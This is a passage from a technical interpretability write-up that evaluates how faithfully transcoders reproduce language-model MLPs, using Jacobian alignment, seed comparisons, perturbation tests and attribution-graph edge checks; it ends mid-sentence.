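The encoder match matters as much as the decoder match, because a feature can write nearly the same output as a neuron but respond to different inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took features whose decoders closely matched a neuron's but whose encoders matched to varying degrees. They tested how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature fired, using AUC, the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature fires than on one where it doesn't (or less active, if the feature tracks the negative sign). The median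 AUC was about 0.998 for features with an encoder cosine above 0.85, but only about 0.61 for those with a cosine between 0.3 and 0.5, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Which features carry the alignment

The figure of about 0.3 for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B comes from the paper's main text. Its results table gives separate scores for several transcoders trained on that layer:

| Transcoder | Active features | Output error | Jacobian alignment |
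|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 19.5% | 0.225 |
| TopK | 64 | 16.6% | 0.276 |
| *Gemma Scope 2*, sparser | 47 | 15.6% | 0.202 |
| *Gemma Scope 2*, denser | 154 | 10.6% | 0.296 |

The output errors of the TopK and *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders aren't strictly comparable, because they predict different targets. Within each kind, transcoders with more active features align better, but rank alone could account for this. The ceiling that rank sets on the score can grow at most as fast as the square root of the number of active features. Going from 47 to 154 active features could therefore raise the ceiling by a factor of up to 1.81, and the score rose by a factor of 1.47. Rank can't explain why the sparser *Gemma Scope 2* transcoder scores below the TopK transcoder with only 32 active features, so the training method must matter too.

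Shabalin and Piotrowski then split each *Gemma Scope 2* transcoder's Jacobian into the part from neuron features and the part from all other features. At layer 22, the neuron features alone matched the full transcoder's alignment of about 0.3, while the other features reached about 0.05. The two groups are similar in size on a typical late-layer token, so a difference in rank can't explain much of this gap.

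Part of the result, that neuron features align with the MLP, is expected from their definition. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of terms from its neurons, and a neuron feature by definition resembles one of those neurons. If the two have a cosine of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder, the feature's contribution to the Jacobian has a cosine of at least 0.49 with the neuron's (taking the neuron's read direction as fixed). The definition doesn't guarantee that the other features score low. A feature that correctly combined several neurons' read and write directions would also match the MLP's Jacobian, but there seem to be few of these.

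A score of 0.05 is still more than a hundred times what random directions would typically give in a stream of 2,560 dimensions. Some of that score may come from behaviour that is the same on every token. A shuffled-token baseline would show how much, but Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report one. The scores also imply that the other features contribute little to the transcoder's response. If the two parts of the Jacobian don't overlap, the score stays at 0.3 or above after adding the second part only if that part is at most about a third as large as the first. If the parts were equal in size, the score would drop to 0.25. The published figures are too rounded to settle this, but the other features probably cause less wrong input dependence than you would expect from how many there are.

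Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same split in the other layers and in all six *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders they evaluated, a sparser and a denser one for each of Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B. The curve for the neuron features almost exactly matches the full transcoder's. The other features stay near 0.1 across most layers and do better only in the last few, for reasons Shabalin and Piotrowski say are unclear.

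In late layers, the pruned MLP, which keeps as many neurons as the transcoder has active features, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder at all three model sizes. This would put the pruned MLP's score somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5 at layer 22. Since it also got most of the way to the rank ceiling, the ceiling is probably well below 1. If the ceiling were 0.5, for example, the strongest singular directions of the MLP's Jacobian, one for each active feature, would account for only a quarter of the Jacobian's squared size.

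### Training seeds and initial weights

If a feature reflects something in the MLP, it should appear again in a second training run with different random initial weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in the seed. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

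| Features in the transcoder | Shared between seeds | Neuron features | Both | Shared, as a share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

More than 90% of neuron features recurred at each of these widths. Widening the transcoder about thirtyfold only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features, so most of the added features were specific to one run. Neuron features' share of activations also fell, from 25.0% to 12.8%. Since the alignment comes from neuron features, this fall might help explain why Lindsey and colleagues' transcoders got worse with size. But in a second training setup, which used JumpReLU, neuron features' share stayed near 47% as the transcoder widened, so the explanation may not generalize.

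JumpReLU training also produced the main exception to the seed result. With 262,000 features, a JumpReLU transcoder had about 67,000 features that recurred between seeds but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features didn't copy a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski note this group but don't explain it. Their claim that only neuron features recur therefore applies only to their TopK training, whereas the *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders in the Jacobian experiments use JumpReLU.

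A feature's recurrence across runs also doesn't prove that its input dependence is correct. Two runs train on the same text and minimise the same loss, so if a merged feature that depends on two correlated sources lowers the loss, both runs may learn it. It is safer to infer a mistake from disagreement, because when two runs reach similar output errors with different encoders, at most one set of encoders can describe the MLP's input dependence.

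Comparing trained encoders with their initial weights shows more directly where some of the arbitrary input dependence comes from. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, the encoders of neuron features ended up nearly orthogonal to their starting directions. The encoders of other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, and many stayed above 0.8. Neuron features fire more often and so receive more updates, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that firing frequency didn't fully account for the difference.

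A cosine of 0.48 means that about 23% of the encoder's squared length still lies along a random vector. This random component can't explain most of the misalignment by itself. In 2,560 dimensions, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to the direction the feature should read, so an encoder with a random component of this size could still have a cosine of up to 0.88 with that direction. For a typical feature, the part that training changed must therefore also be wrong, or at least different from anything in the MLP's Jacobian.

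The JumpReLU result again differs. In a run with the same initial scale, most features that still fired had rotated well away from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. Only the dead features, which never fired, remained spread across the whole range.

### Worse output error, better predictions

Neurons also did well in a test that involves no derivatives. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacement models from pruned MLPs, keeping only the most active neurons in each layer. They then measured the KL divergence between the replacement's next-token probabilities and the original model's, which is zero when the two are identical. The pruned MLPs did badly at first, and on Gemma 3 4B their output error was above 100%, probably because of the normalisation after the MLP. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map on each pruned output, the KL divergence fell below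 that of the transcoders, though the output error stayed substantially higher. Adding a skip connection and further correction terms reduced the output error but not the KL divergence. The pattern held across the models they tested.

A transcoder can have a lower output error than a set of neurons but a higher KL divergence, because squared error counts every output direction equally, including ones that barely affect the model's predictions. Suppose an MLP's output has a variance of 9 along a direction that has no effect on later layers and a variance of 1 along a direction that does. A transcoder that reproduces only the first direction has an output error of 10% but loses everything in the output that affects the prediction. Neurons that reproduce only the second have an output error of 90% but leave the prediction unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders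 learn improves reconstruction but isn't relevant to the model's behaviour.

However, the setup favours the neurons. Their linear maps were trained partly on KL divergence, the metric used in the comparison, and each map has about 6.6 million weights in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe no such tuning for the transcoders. Giving each transcoder the same kind of map would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons rather than the maps.

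The Jacobian baseline used pruned neurons without any learned map. These neurons match the MLP's derivative better than a transcoder does, but before tuning they predict the MLP's output worse than a constant would. That is a good reason to report the output error next to the alignment.

### Cross-layer transcoders

For each feature in the open cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the share of its squared decoder length that goes to later layers:

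$$\frac{\sum_{L' > L} \lVert d^{\,L \to L'} \rVert^2}{\sum_{L' \ge L} \lVert d^{\,L \to L'} \rVert^2}$$

Here $L$ is the layer the feature reads and $d^{\,L \to L'}$ is what it writes to layer $L'$. At four layers in each model, this share correlated negatively with how closely the feature's encoder matched the nearest neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Features that didn't resemble a neuron generally sent more than 80% of their squared decoder length to later layers, while a distinct group of neuron-like features in late layers sent about half.

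Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original model's computation. It fits the argument by Lange and colleagues that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to skip intermediate steps. But the measurement compares weights, not Jacobians. A feature that writes to later layers could stand in for a chain of neurons that does produce those outputs. Testing whether the feature responds to the same inputs as that chain would require carrying derivatives through the intermediate layers.

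### Whether a low score is a fault

Olah argues that superposition "blurs" the MLP's Jacobian, adding small singular values that a transcoder need not copy. This could explain why the rank ceiling is below 1, but not why transcoders fall short of the ceiling. A good transcoder, on Olah's account, captures the large singular values and so should score close to the ceiling.

In late layers, the transcoder's cosine with the MLP's Jacobian is 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of the neuron baseline with the same number of active units. If the transcoder had undone the superposition, its cosine should be higher. Suppose, for example, that a concept is spread over ten active neurons. Half of the squared length of each neuron's read vector lies along a direction shared by all ten and half along a direction of its own, and the write vectors are split the same way. One of these neurons has a cosine of 0.57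 with the Jacobian of all ten, while a single feature that reads and writes along the shared directions has a cosine of 0.88.

Gating might account for some of the loss, because a fixed encoder can't match a gated neuron's changing read direction. If the neuron's gate and up weights are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the encoder's direction and the neuron's read direction can drop as low as 0.71. If every neuron were at this limit, fixed read directions would reduce a neuron score of 0.4 to about 0.28. Highly active neurons are usually far from this limit, so the real effect is probably smaller. Giving each neuron in the baseline a fixed read direction would measure it.

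Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on a sparse language model, which they had trained so that each neuron would specialise. The model's neurons scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss (guessing gives 0.5). The transcoder's encoders still ended up far from the neurons' true read directions. Superposition is unlikely to explain this mismatch, so transcoders can read the wrong inputs even when the MLP has little of it to undo.

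Researchers dispute how much superposition ordinary models have. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs, starting with those in a well-studied image model. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) present language-model neurons as sparse, predictable units that people can describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

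That last result is compatible with Olah's blur, though it seems to count against it. A neuron might respond both to "red" and to "transparent". On a token about red, it contributes only one concept, but its derivative still includes a response to the "transparent" direction, because moving the input that way would change the neuron's activation. A neuron can therefore contribute one concept at a time and still add unrelated directions to the Jacobian on every token where it is active.

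There is also evidence that the tail matters. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured the share of neurons a model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. In Gemma 3 27B, that would average about 4,600 neurons per layer, while the Jacobian baseline kept only around 41 to match the sparser 27B transcoder. Weakly active neurons don't correspond one to one with small singular values, and the learned maps in the KL experiment show that a model can make up for some of the missing ones. But if removing thousands of weaker neurons damages the predictions, it is risky to treat everything below the rank ceiling as an artifact.

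### Concepts that single neurons don't capture

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features can be more specific than single neurons. They tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they picked the single feature and the single neuron that best detected it. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the text that activated the neuron most strongly almost never did. Small groups of neurons could still detect the phrases well, with an average AUC above 0.98 for groups of eight, so the information is present in the layer even though no single neuron is dedicated to it. In another case, transcoder features for the colour red combined several neurons that each had other meanings.

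Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain whether such features are faithful combinations of neurons or a convenient description that the model doesn't use. The average Jacobian alignment can't show which is true, because these features fire too rarely. Each phrase in the test occurred at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens, and a phrase at that minimum rate would be expected to occur 0.024 times in the 8,000 tokens of the Jacobian evaluation. Scoring these features individually would require text chosen to activate them.

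These results come from base models, which have had no chat training, and mostly from English text. All the transcoders in the Jacobian experiments replace dense MLPs. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small MLPs, individual neurons may already be more specialised. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best neuron's top example contained the target phrase 20.1% of the time.

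## Testing whether the result holds for larger changes to the input

Researchers who study circuits usually make large changes to a model. They remove a layer's output (an ablation) or swap in the output from another prompt, and the Jacobian at the starting point may predict the result badly. Take the neuron $y = \text{ReLU}(2a - b)$ at $a = 1$, $b = 4$, where it is off and its Jacobian is zero. The Jacobian predicts that removing $b$ will do nothing. In fact, setting $b$ to zero switches the neuron on and raises the output from 0 to 2. (Examples and estimates without a named source are direct calculations.)

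A transcoder can match the MLP's Jacobian and still respond differently to an ablation. Suppose the MLP computes $\text{ReLU}(a)$, and $a$ is always above 1 in the training text. A transcoder computing $\text{ReLU}(a - 1) + 1$ has the same outputs and derivatives on all of that text. If a researcher ablates $a$ by setting it to 0, the MLP's output drops to 0, but the transcoder's drops only to 1.

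The Jacobian can also show a fault that a large change doesn't. In the earlier feature-splitting example, the MLP computes $\text{ReLU}(a)$ and the transcoder computes

$$\text{ReLU}(a + 3c - 3) + \text{ReLU}(a - 3c)$$

where $c$ is 1 in French text and 0 elsewhere. At $a = 2$, $c = 1$, the transcoder's derivative with respect to $c$ is 3, although the MLP ignores $c$. As $c$ falls from 1 to 0, the transcoder's output drops from 2 to 1 at the halfway point and then climbs back to 2. Changing French to English therefore leaves the output where it was, as it does in the MLP. The fault appears only at values of $c$ that never occur in text.

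For a layer $f$ with a continuous activation function, the exact effect of adding $v$ to the input is the average of the Jacobian's predictions along the way:

$$f(x + v) - f(x) = \int_0^1 J(x + tv)\,v\,dt$$

The output of a transcoder with JumpReLU or TopK features can also jump when features switch on or off along the path, and these jumps have to be added to the integral of the Jacobian. To respond to $v$ as the MLP does, the transcoder must match the MLP's total change in output over the whole path, but the Jacobian at $x$ describes only the start of that path.

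People who search for circuits have also run into this problem. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that averaging gradients along a path gave more faithful circuits on many tasks than using a single gradient, though running the interventions themselves sometimes worked better. For a single layer there is little reason to approximate, since running the MLP and the transcoder once each on the changed input gives the exact answer.

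### How nearly linear MLPs are

The Jacobian would be enough to describe the effect of larger input changes if MLPs were close to linear over realistic distances. Farnik and colleagues tested for this linearity with their paired input and output autoencoders. They varied the activation of one input feature, kept the other input features fixed, and recorded the activation of one output feature. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, and 2% were neither.

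They also subtracted 1 from the input feature's activation, which had a median of 2.5. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, a small open language model, the Jacobian entry almost exactly predicted the size of the resulting change for 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs. Most of the failures occurred because the input feature started close to a point where the output feature's activation jumps, and subtracting 1 moved it past that point into a region where the output feature was off.

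This is good evidence that the Jacobian is informative about more than infinitesimal changes, but the 97.7% includes many pairs that are easy to predict because the output feature barely changes. The median pair in that layer had an average absolute Jacobian entry of about 0.0007, so subtracting 1 from the input feature would have almost no effect on the output feature.

The changes were also small compared with an ablation. If an input's 32 active features all had the median activation and their decoder directions were perpendicular, subtracting 1 from one feature's activation would move the input by about 7% of its length. Farnik and colleagues also varied only active features, whereas removing an attention layer's output can change many features at once, including ones that were inactive before.

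Their MLPs were ungated, and gating makes the effects of large changes harder to predict. For example, a gated neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(p)\,q$ outputs 4 at $p = q = 2$. If one upstream source supplies both $p$ and $q$, the derivative predicts that removing this source lowers the output by 8, but the output actually drops by 4.

Finally, these results are for the MLP, expressed in features that Farnik and colleagues had trained to have a sparse Jacobian. That training itself made more of the curves linear. A transcoder has its own thresholds, and these results don't show that they lie where the MLP's neurons switch.

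### Three tests on a single layer

The next three tests combine standard techniques. They aren't a published protocol, and the suggested sizes are rules of thumb.

Let $h$ be the residual stream just before the MLP's normalisation. Let $f(h)$ be the MLP's output and $g(h)$ the transcoder's prediction, with all normalisation denominators recomputed for each input. For a changed vector $h'$, compute

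$$\Delta f = f(h') - f(h), \qquad \Delta g = g(h') - g(h)$$

Subtracting each layer's own starting output keeps the transcoder's ordinary prediction error out of the comparison.

**Moving along an ignored direction.** This test uses a direction $v$ that the MLP ignores, either on this token or on average over tokens. The component of $v$ along $h$ is removed because the third test covers it. The input is then changed to $h' = h + \alpha v$, with $|\alpha|$ increased in steps for both signs of $\alpha$. The measurements are the sizes of $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ and the number of transcoder features that switch on or off. The cosine between $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ is uninformative here because $\Delta f$ should be close to zero.

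If $\Delta g$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$ from the start, the test confirms the dependence that the Jacobian showed. If $\Delta g$ stays near zero and then rises suddenly, a feature has switched on, which the Jacobian could not have shown. Sometimes the MLP also starts to respond to $v$. For example, an inactive neuron with a pre-activation of −0.3 that gains 0.5 per unit of $\alpha$ switches on at $\alpha = 0.6$. Beyond that point, a change in the transcoder's output is an error only to the extent that it differs from the change in the MLP's output.

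A sensible unit for $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of $v \cdot h$ over real tokens. Steps of half, one and two standard deviations stay within ordinary variation for most directions. Setting the size as a percentage of the vector's length can push the input well outside that range. If a 2,560-dimensional stream varied equally in every dimension, one standard deviation would be about 2% of the typical length, so a 10% push would be about five standard deviations. Ignored directions may vary even less, so the same push would be even larger relative to their normal variation.

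Pushing too far can expose faults that ordinary text never triggers. Suppose a transcoder has a stray feature $\text{ReLU}(c - 1)$ and $c$ never exceeds 0.8 in real text. Pushing $c$ to 3 changes the transcoder's output but not the MLP's, but no ordinary prompt would raise $c$ that far. The fault would still matter to someone who planned to steer the model that hard. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero did not change the model's output noticeably. The largest push should therefore match the largest intervention that someone intends to make with the transcoder.

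Replacing the attention output with one from another prompt tests for misattribution between the attention layer and everything before it. Let $h = r + o$ be the residual stream just before the MLP, where $o$ is the output of the preceding attention layer and $r$ is the rest of the stream. The changed input is $h' = r + o'$, where $o'$ is the attention output at a comparable token in the second prompt.

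In the earlier two-source example, the MLP reads $w$, which the attention layer writes, and the transcoder reads its near-copy $u$ from the embedding. Suppose $u = 1$ and $w = 1.1$. Replacing only $w$ with its value from the second prompt, 0.4, lowers the MLP's output from 1.1 to 0.4 but leaves the transcoder's at 1. Replacing the whole residual vector would have hidden the mistake, because $u$ and $w$ would have changed together.

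We can compare $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ by recording the cosine between them, the ratio of their sizes, and the relative error $\lVert \Delta f - \Delta g \rVert^2 / \lVert \Delta f \rVert^2$, again summing over tokens before dividing. It also helps to repeat the test with $r$ swapped and $o$ fixed, because a transcoder that depends too little on the attention layer may depend too much on the rest of the stream.

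The size of a swap comes from real data, but the combination of $r$ and $o'$ may not be realistic. In the example, the swap makes $u - w$ equal to 0.6, although its standard deviation is only 0.1. This is partly unavoidable, because we can't separate two correlated sources without breaking their correlation. However, a small break is often enough to reveal a difference between the MLP and the transcoder. If the second prompt supplies $w = 1.0$, the MLP's output changes by 0.1 and the transcoder's still doesn't change.

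It makes sense to start with second prompts that share the current token and most of the context, then move to more distant ones. Blending $o$ and $o'$ in steps shows whether a disagreement grows gradually or appears when something switches on or off. If the transcoder fails only on very different prompts, the reason may simply be that the inputs are unlike any in its training data.

The choice of second prompt also affects what the test measures. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways ablation experiments differ and points out that setting activations to zero measures something different from replacing them with an average. Swapping in the attention output from a nearly identical prompt tests the transcoder only on what differs between the two prompts. Setting $o$ to zero tests it on everything the attention layer contributed, but usually produces a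 less realistic input.

We can rescale the residual vector by setting $h' = s\,h$ for values of $s$ around 1. The MLP's normalisation removes the change, so $\Delta f$ should be almost zero. For the transcoder, we can record $\lVert \Delta g \rVert / \lVert g(h) \rVert$ and the number of features that switch on or off.

A transcoder that takes the normalised vector as input should show no change either. If it does change, the code probably has a bug, such as holding the normalisation denominator fixed. A transcoder that takes $h$ directly will respond, and the Jacobian already predicts part of that response. The test also captures the effect of features that switch on or off as $h$ gets longer or shorter.

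We can choose reasonable values of $s$ by measuring the lengths of real residual vectors at the same layer, ideally for the same token in different contexts. Lengths from other layers are a poor guide, since Ameisen and colleagues report that the residual vector grows through the layers of their 18-layer model, as it does in many others. Interventions also change the length. A range of 0.9 to 1.1 covers many ordinary experiments, but adding a perpendicular vector half as long as $h$ makes the result 12% longer, which is just outside that range.

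Extreme values of $s$ can give misleading results. At $s = 10$, a transcoder that takes $h$ directly as input will almost certainly fail, even if it works well at realistic lengths. At $s = 0.001$, the small constant $\epsilon$ inside the normalisation is no longer negligible. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a vector whose root-mean-square size is 1 before scaling, the MLP's input shrinks to 71% of its usual size, so the MLP's output appears to depend on the vector's length, although in practice it doesn't.

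### Perturbing a whole replacement model

An intervention's effects pass through many layers, and a small mismatch in one can grow in the next. Ameisen and colleagues measured this in their 18-layer model by comparing the original with the local replacement model. They froze the attention patterns in both, so that the two agree exactly before any change. They compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

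They changed the models at one token position at a time, in three ways:

- adding a feature's encoder direction to the residual stream
- adding a random direction to the residual stream
- changing the activation of an upstream feature.

They think the third is the closest to real data. Random directions may fall where the model is fairly inactive, while the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder directions.

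At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones in each model and compared the two differences. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised mean squared error about 0.4. If these averages described a single typical case, the replacement's response would be either about the same size as the original model's or about 60% of it, the only two ratios that fit both numbers.

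Agreement worsened with each additional layer. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size could be badly wrong, especially in replacement models with more features. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators contribute to the error in size. In the original model, a perturbation that lengthens the residual vector also increases the number that later layers divide by, which shrinks the effect. The local replacement model lacks this correction, so part of the error in size may be unrelated to what the transcoder's encoders read.

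Cross-layer transcoders did not clearly outperform single-layer ones. Their cosine similarities were similar, and the single-layer version had a lower squared error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest single-layer version errors built up slightly faster over several layers. Adding features did not improve cosine similarity, which was slightly lower in the largest cross-layer transcoders when the researchers perturbed upstream features.

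A cosine of 0.8 can't be compared directly with the Jacobian alignment of about 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 3 4B. Jacobian alignment counts every input direction equally, while changing an upstream feature moves the residual stream in a direction that the model uses. The residual connection can also raise the cosine, as it can for Jacobians, when the comparison uses changes in the whole residual stream. If the two MLP responses were perpendicular to each other and to the perturbation, and each as large as the perturbation, the changes in the residual stream would still have a cosine of 0.5. Comparing only the changes in the MLP outputs avoids this.

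### Clean inputs and inputs with earlier errors

When several transcoders run together, each one changes the input to the next. These changes give another test of mechanistic faithfulness, and no one has to choose a direction or a size. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used this test on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They evaluated transcoders in three ways:

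- **Clean input:** transcoders replace all four MLPs, but each reads the residual stream from the original model.
- **Error-propagating:** transcoders replace all four MLPs, and each reads a stream that contains the errors of the earlier ones.
- **Single-layer:** a transcoder replaces one MLP at a time, and the rest of the model stays as it was.

A perfect copy of each MLP would score the same in all three, because there would be no errors to pass on. For an imperfect transcoder, suppose the earlier layers add an error $e$ to its input $x$. If it responds to changes as the MLP does, then

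$$g(x + e) - g(x) \approx f(x + e) - f(x)$$

and the error does about as much damage as it would have done in the original model. A transcoder that merely fits the MLP's outputs on clean inputs could respond to $e$ in some quite different way.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained separate transcoders with 8, 16 and 32 active features per layer. The next table shows how much the single-layer transcoders raised the language model's loss, which was 2.71 with its original MLPs.

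| Trained with | Tested the same way | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with earlier errors |
| Earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four at once |

An increase of 3 means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 20 in the geometric average. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained with earlier errors learns to correct those errors as well as to imitate its MLP. This correction does harm on clean inputs, which have no errors to correct.

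However, Bushnaq and colleagues trained these transcoders to match the language model's final predictions, whereas an ordinary transcoder is trained to match the output of its own MLP. When four transcoders are trained together on the final predictions, one can compensate for another's errors, so none has to match its MLP closely. Ordinary transcoders have less freedom to deviate from their MLPs, so a change of protocol might degrade their performance less.

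The transcoders trained one layer at a time are the most similar to ordinary ones, and they were also the most robust. Their loss increase rose from 0.13–0.19 for one layer to 0.56–0.99 for all four. Adding up four single-layer increases would give 0.52–0.76, so much of the rise could come from having four imperfect layers instead of one. The rest would need another explanation, such as a wrong response to errors from earlier layers.

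Bushnaq and colleagues also tested their method, adversarial parameter decomposition. It splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces and keeps only those that matter for a given input, so what remains still uses the original model's weights and nonlinearities. Its loss increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 under all three protocols. Transcoders did better when their training and testing matched; for example, those with 16 active features reached 0.23 on clean inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the difference as an expected drawback of faithfulness. Their method was also partly prepared for the tests, since its training randomly removed pieces from different layers and so exposed it to inputs much like those in the tests.

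Anyone applying the three protocols to ordinary transcoders can add a control that separates the damage done by the earlier transcoders' errors from the damage done by later transcoders responding wrongly to them. The control adds the errors recorded from the earlier transcoders to the original model's residual stream and leaves the later MLPs in place. If this raises the original model's loss about as much as letting errors propagate raises the replacement model's loss, the later transcoders are responding to the errors roughly as the MLPs would. A much larger rise in the replacement model would suggest that the later transcoders are responding wrongly.

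## How wrong input dependence changes a circuit, and how to check an edge

A transcoder's encoders matter most when someone uses it to draw an attribution graph, because they determine every edge into a feature. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from an upstream feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ as

$$A_{i \to j} = z_i\, u_j^\top F\, d_i$$

where the matrix $F$ carries a vector from the place where feature $i$ writes it to the place where feature $j$ reads it. $F$ includes the residual connections and the attention heads, with the usual frozen attention patterns and denominators, but not the MLPs in between. For a cross-layer transcoder, one adds up a term like this for every layer that feature $i$ writes to before feature $j$ reads the stream. (Examples and calculations without a named source are direct calculations.)

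Let $s = z_i F d_i$ be the vector that arrives from feature $i$. The edge is then $u_j \cdot s$. Edges from token embeddings and error terms have the same form, each with its own arriving vector. The arriving vectors add up to feature $j$'s input $x$, so the edges add up to its pre-activation, apart from any encoder bias.

Suppose the feature should read the direction $u^*$ but reads $u^* + \delta$ instead. Each edge is then wrong by $\delta \cdot s$, and these errors add up to $\delta \cdot x$, the error in the pre-activation. Training keeps this sum small because a wrong pre-activation usually produces a wrong output, but the individual errors can be large as long as they cancel.

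### An example with two sources

In the earlier example, the MLP computes $\text{ReLU}(w)$, where an attention head writes $w$ and the embedding writes its near-copy $u$. Suppose $u$ and $w$ are both 1 on the current token, and the transcoder has a single feature that computes $\text{ReLU}(0.5u + 0.5w)$. The MLP and the transcoder then both output 1.

| Source | Edge in the graph | Drop in transcoder's output if removed | Drop in MLP's output if removed |
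|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attention head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The graph contains a direct path from the embedding that doesn't exist in the model, and it gives the head half the credit it deserves. Someone who trusted the graph would expect the output to fall by half without the head, but the MLP's output falls to zero. (In a real graph, attention heads aren't nodes. The head's share would go to the earlier tokens or features whose information the head copied.)

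### Longer paths and pruning

These errors grow along a path. To rank nodes, Ameisen and colleagues compute how much each one influences the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They then multiply these shares along each path from a node to the output and add up the products.

Suppose the output depends on a chain of three features. The first should depend only on the attention head, and each of the others only on the feature before it. If all three encoders instead give half their weight to the embedding, the head's share of the influence is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, and the embedding's is 87.5%. The false paths are also shorter than the true one, so the computation looks simpler than it is.

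Taking absolute values can worsen the effect of false edges. Suppose a feature has one correct edge of 1 and two false edges of +2 and −2, from two sources that always carry the same signal as each other. The false edges cancel, so the pre-activation is right. But with absolute values, the total is 5, and the correct source gets only 20% of the influence.

Pruning can then remove the correct sources. If the head in the two-source example copied its 1 in equal parts from three earlier tokens, the embedding would have an influence of 50% and each earlier token would have 16.7%. A researcher who dropped every node below 20% would keep only the embedding, which is the one source the MLP ignores.

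Ameisen and colleagues find that they can usually cut the number of nodes tenfold while lowering a graph's completeness by only 20%. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. In the example, completeness would be 50% whether the researcher kept only the embedding or only the three correct tokens. The score depends on the transcoder's own edges, so it can't show that those edges are wrong.

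### Why the graph still adds up

It is tempting to treat the correct sum of a feature's edges as evidence that the edges are right. But the sum is correct for any encoder at all, since

$$u_j \cdot x = \sum_s u_j \cdot s$$

holds even if $u_j$ is a random vector.

Error terms don't correct the wrong input dependence either. If the embedding writes 1 and the head writes 1.1, the MLP outputs 1.1 and the transcoder outputs 1.05. An error term of 0.05 makes the local replacement model exact. This is under 5% of the output, although nearly half the output comes from the wrong source. The error term also has no incoming edges, so it stays at 0.05 when upstream activations change. Without the head, the local replacement model outputs 0.55 where the original outputs 0.

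Interventions can expose the mistake, but only if one measures more than the feature's activation. Ameisen and colleagues ablated upstream features and found that the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the resulting changes in downstream features' activations. This kind of test confirms a direct edge almost automatically, because the same encoder determines both the edge and the measured activation. In the two-source example, deleting the embedding's contribution lowers the feature's activation from 1 to 0.5, as the edge predicts, but doesn't change the MLP's output.

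The test is more informative about longer paths, which run through real MLPs in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also ablated features and measured the change in the model's output probabilities, which would reveal the mistake. Influence predicted those changes better than activation size or direct edges to the output did.

### The edge check

To test an edge against the MLP, we can compare the source's effect through the MLP with its effect through the transcoder. This check isn't a published method, but it follows from the edge formula. For a source that contributes the vector $s$ to the layer's input, and an output direction $d$, compute

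$$d^\top J_{\text{MLP}}\, s \qquad \text{and} \qquad d^\top J_{\text{TC}}\, s = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} (d \cdot d_i)(u_i \cdot s)$$

where $u_i \cdot s$ is the graph's edge from the source to feature $i$. The transcoder's number is therefore the sum of all paths that run from the source through some feature in this layer to $d$. In the two-source example, the embedding scores 0 through the MLP and 0.5 through the transcoder, while the head scores 1 and 0.5.

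The direction $d$ should be one that matters on the prompt. To explain why the model produced a token, $d$ can be the gradient of that token's logit (its score before the softmax) with respect to the MLP's output. To check a path into a later feature $j$, $d$ can be $F^\top u_j$, the feature's encoder direction carried back to the MLP's output. The normalisation denominators should stay frozen in both Jacobians, as they are in the graph.

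It is cheap to check every source at once. For a gated MLP,

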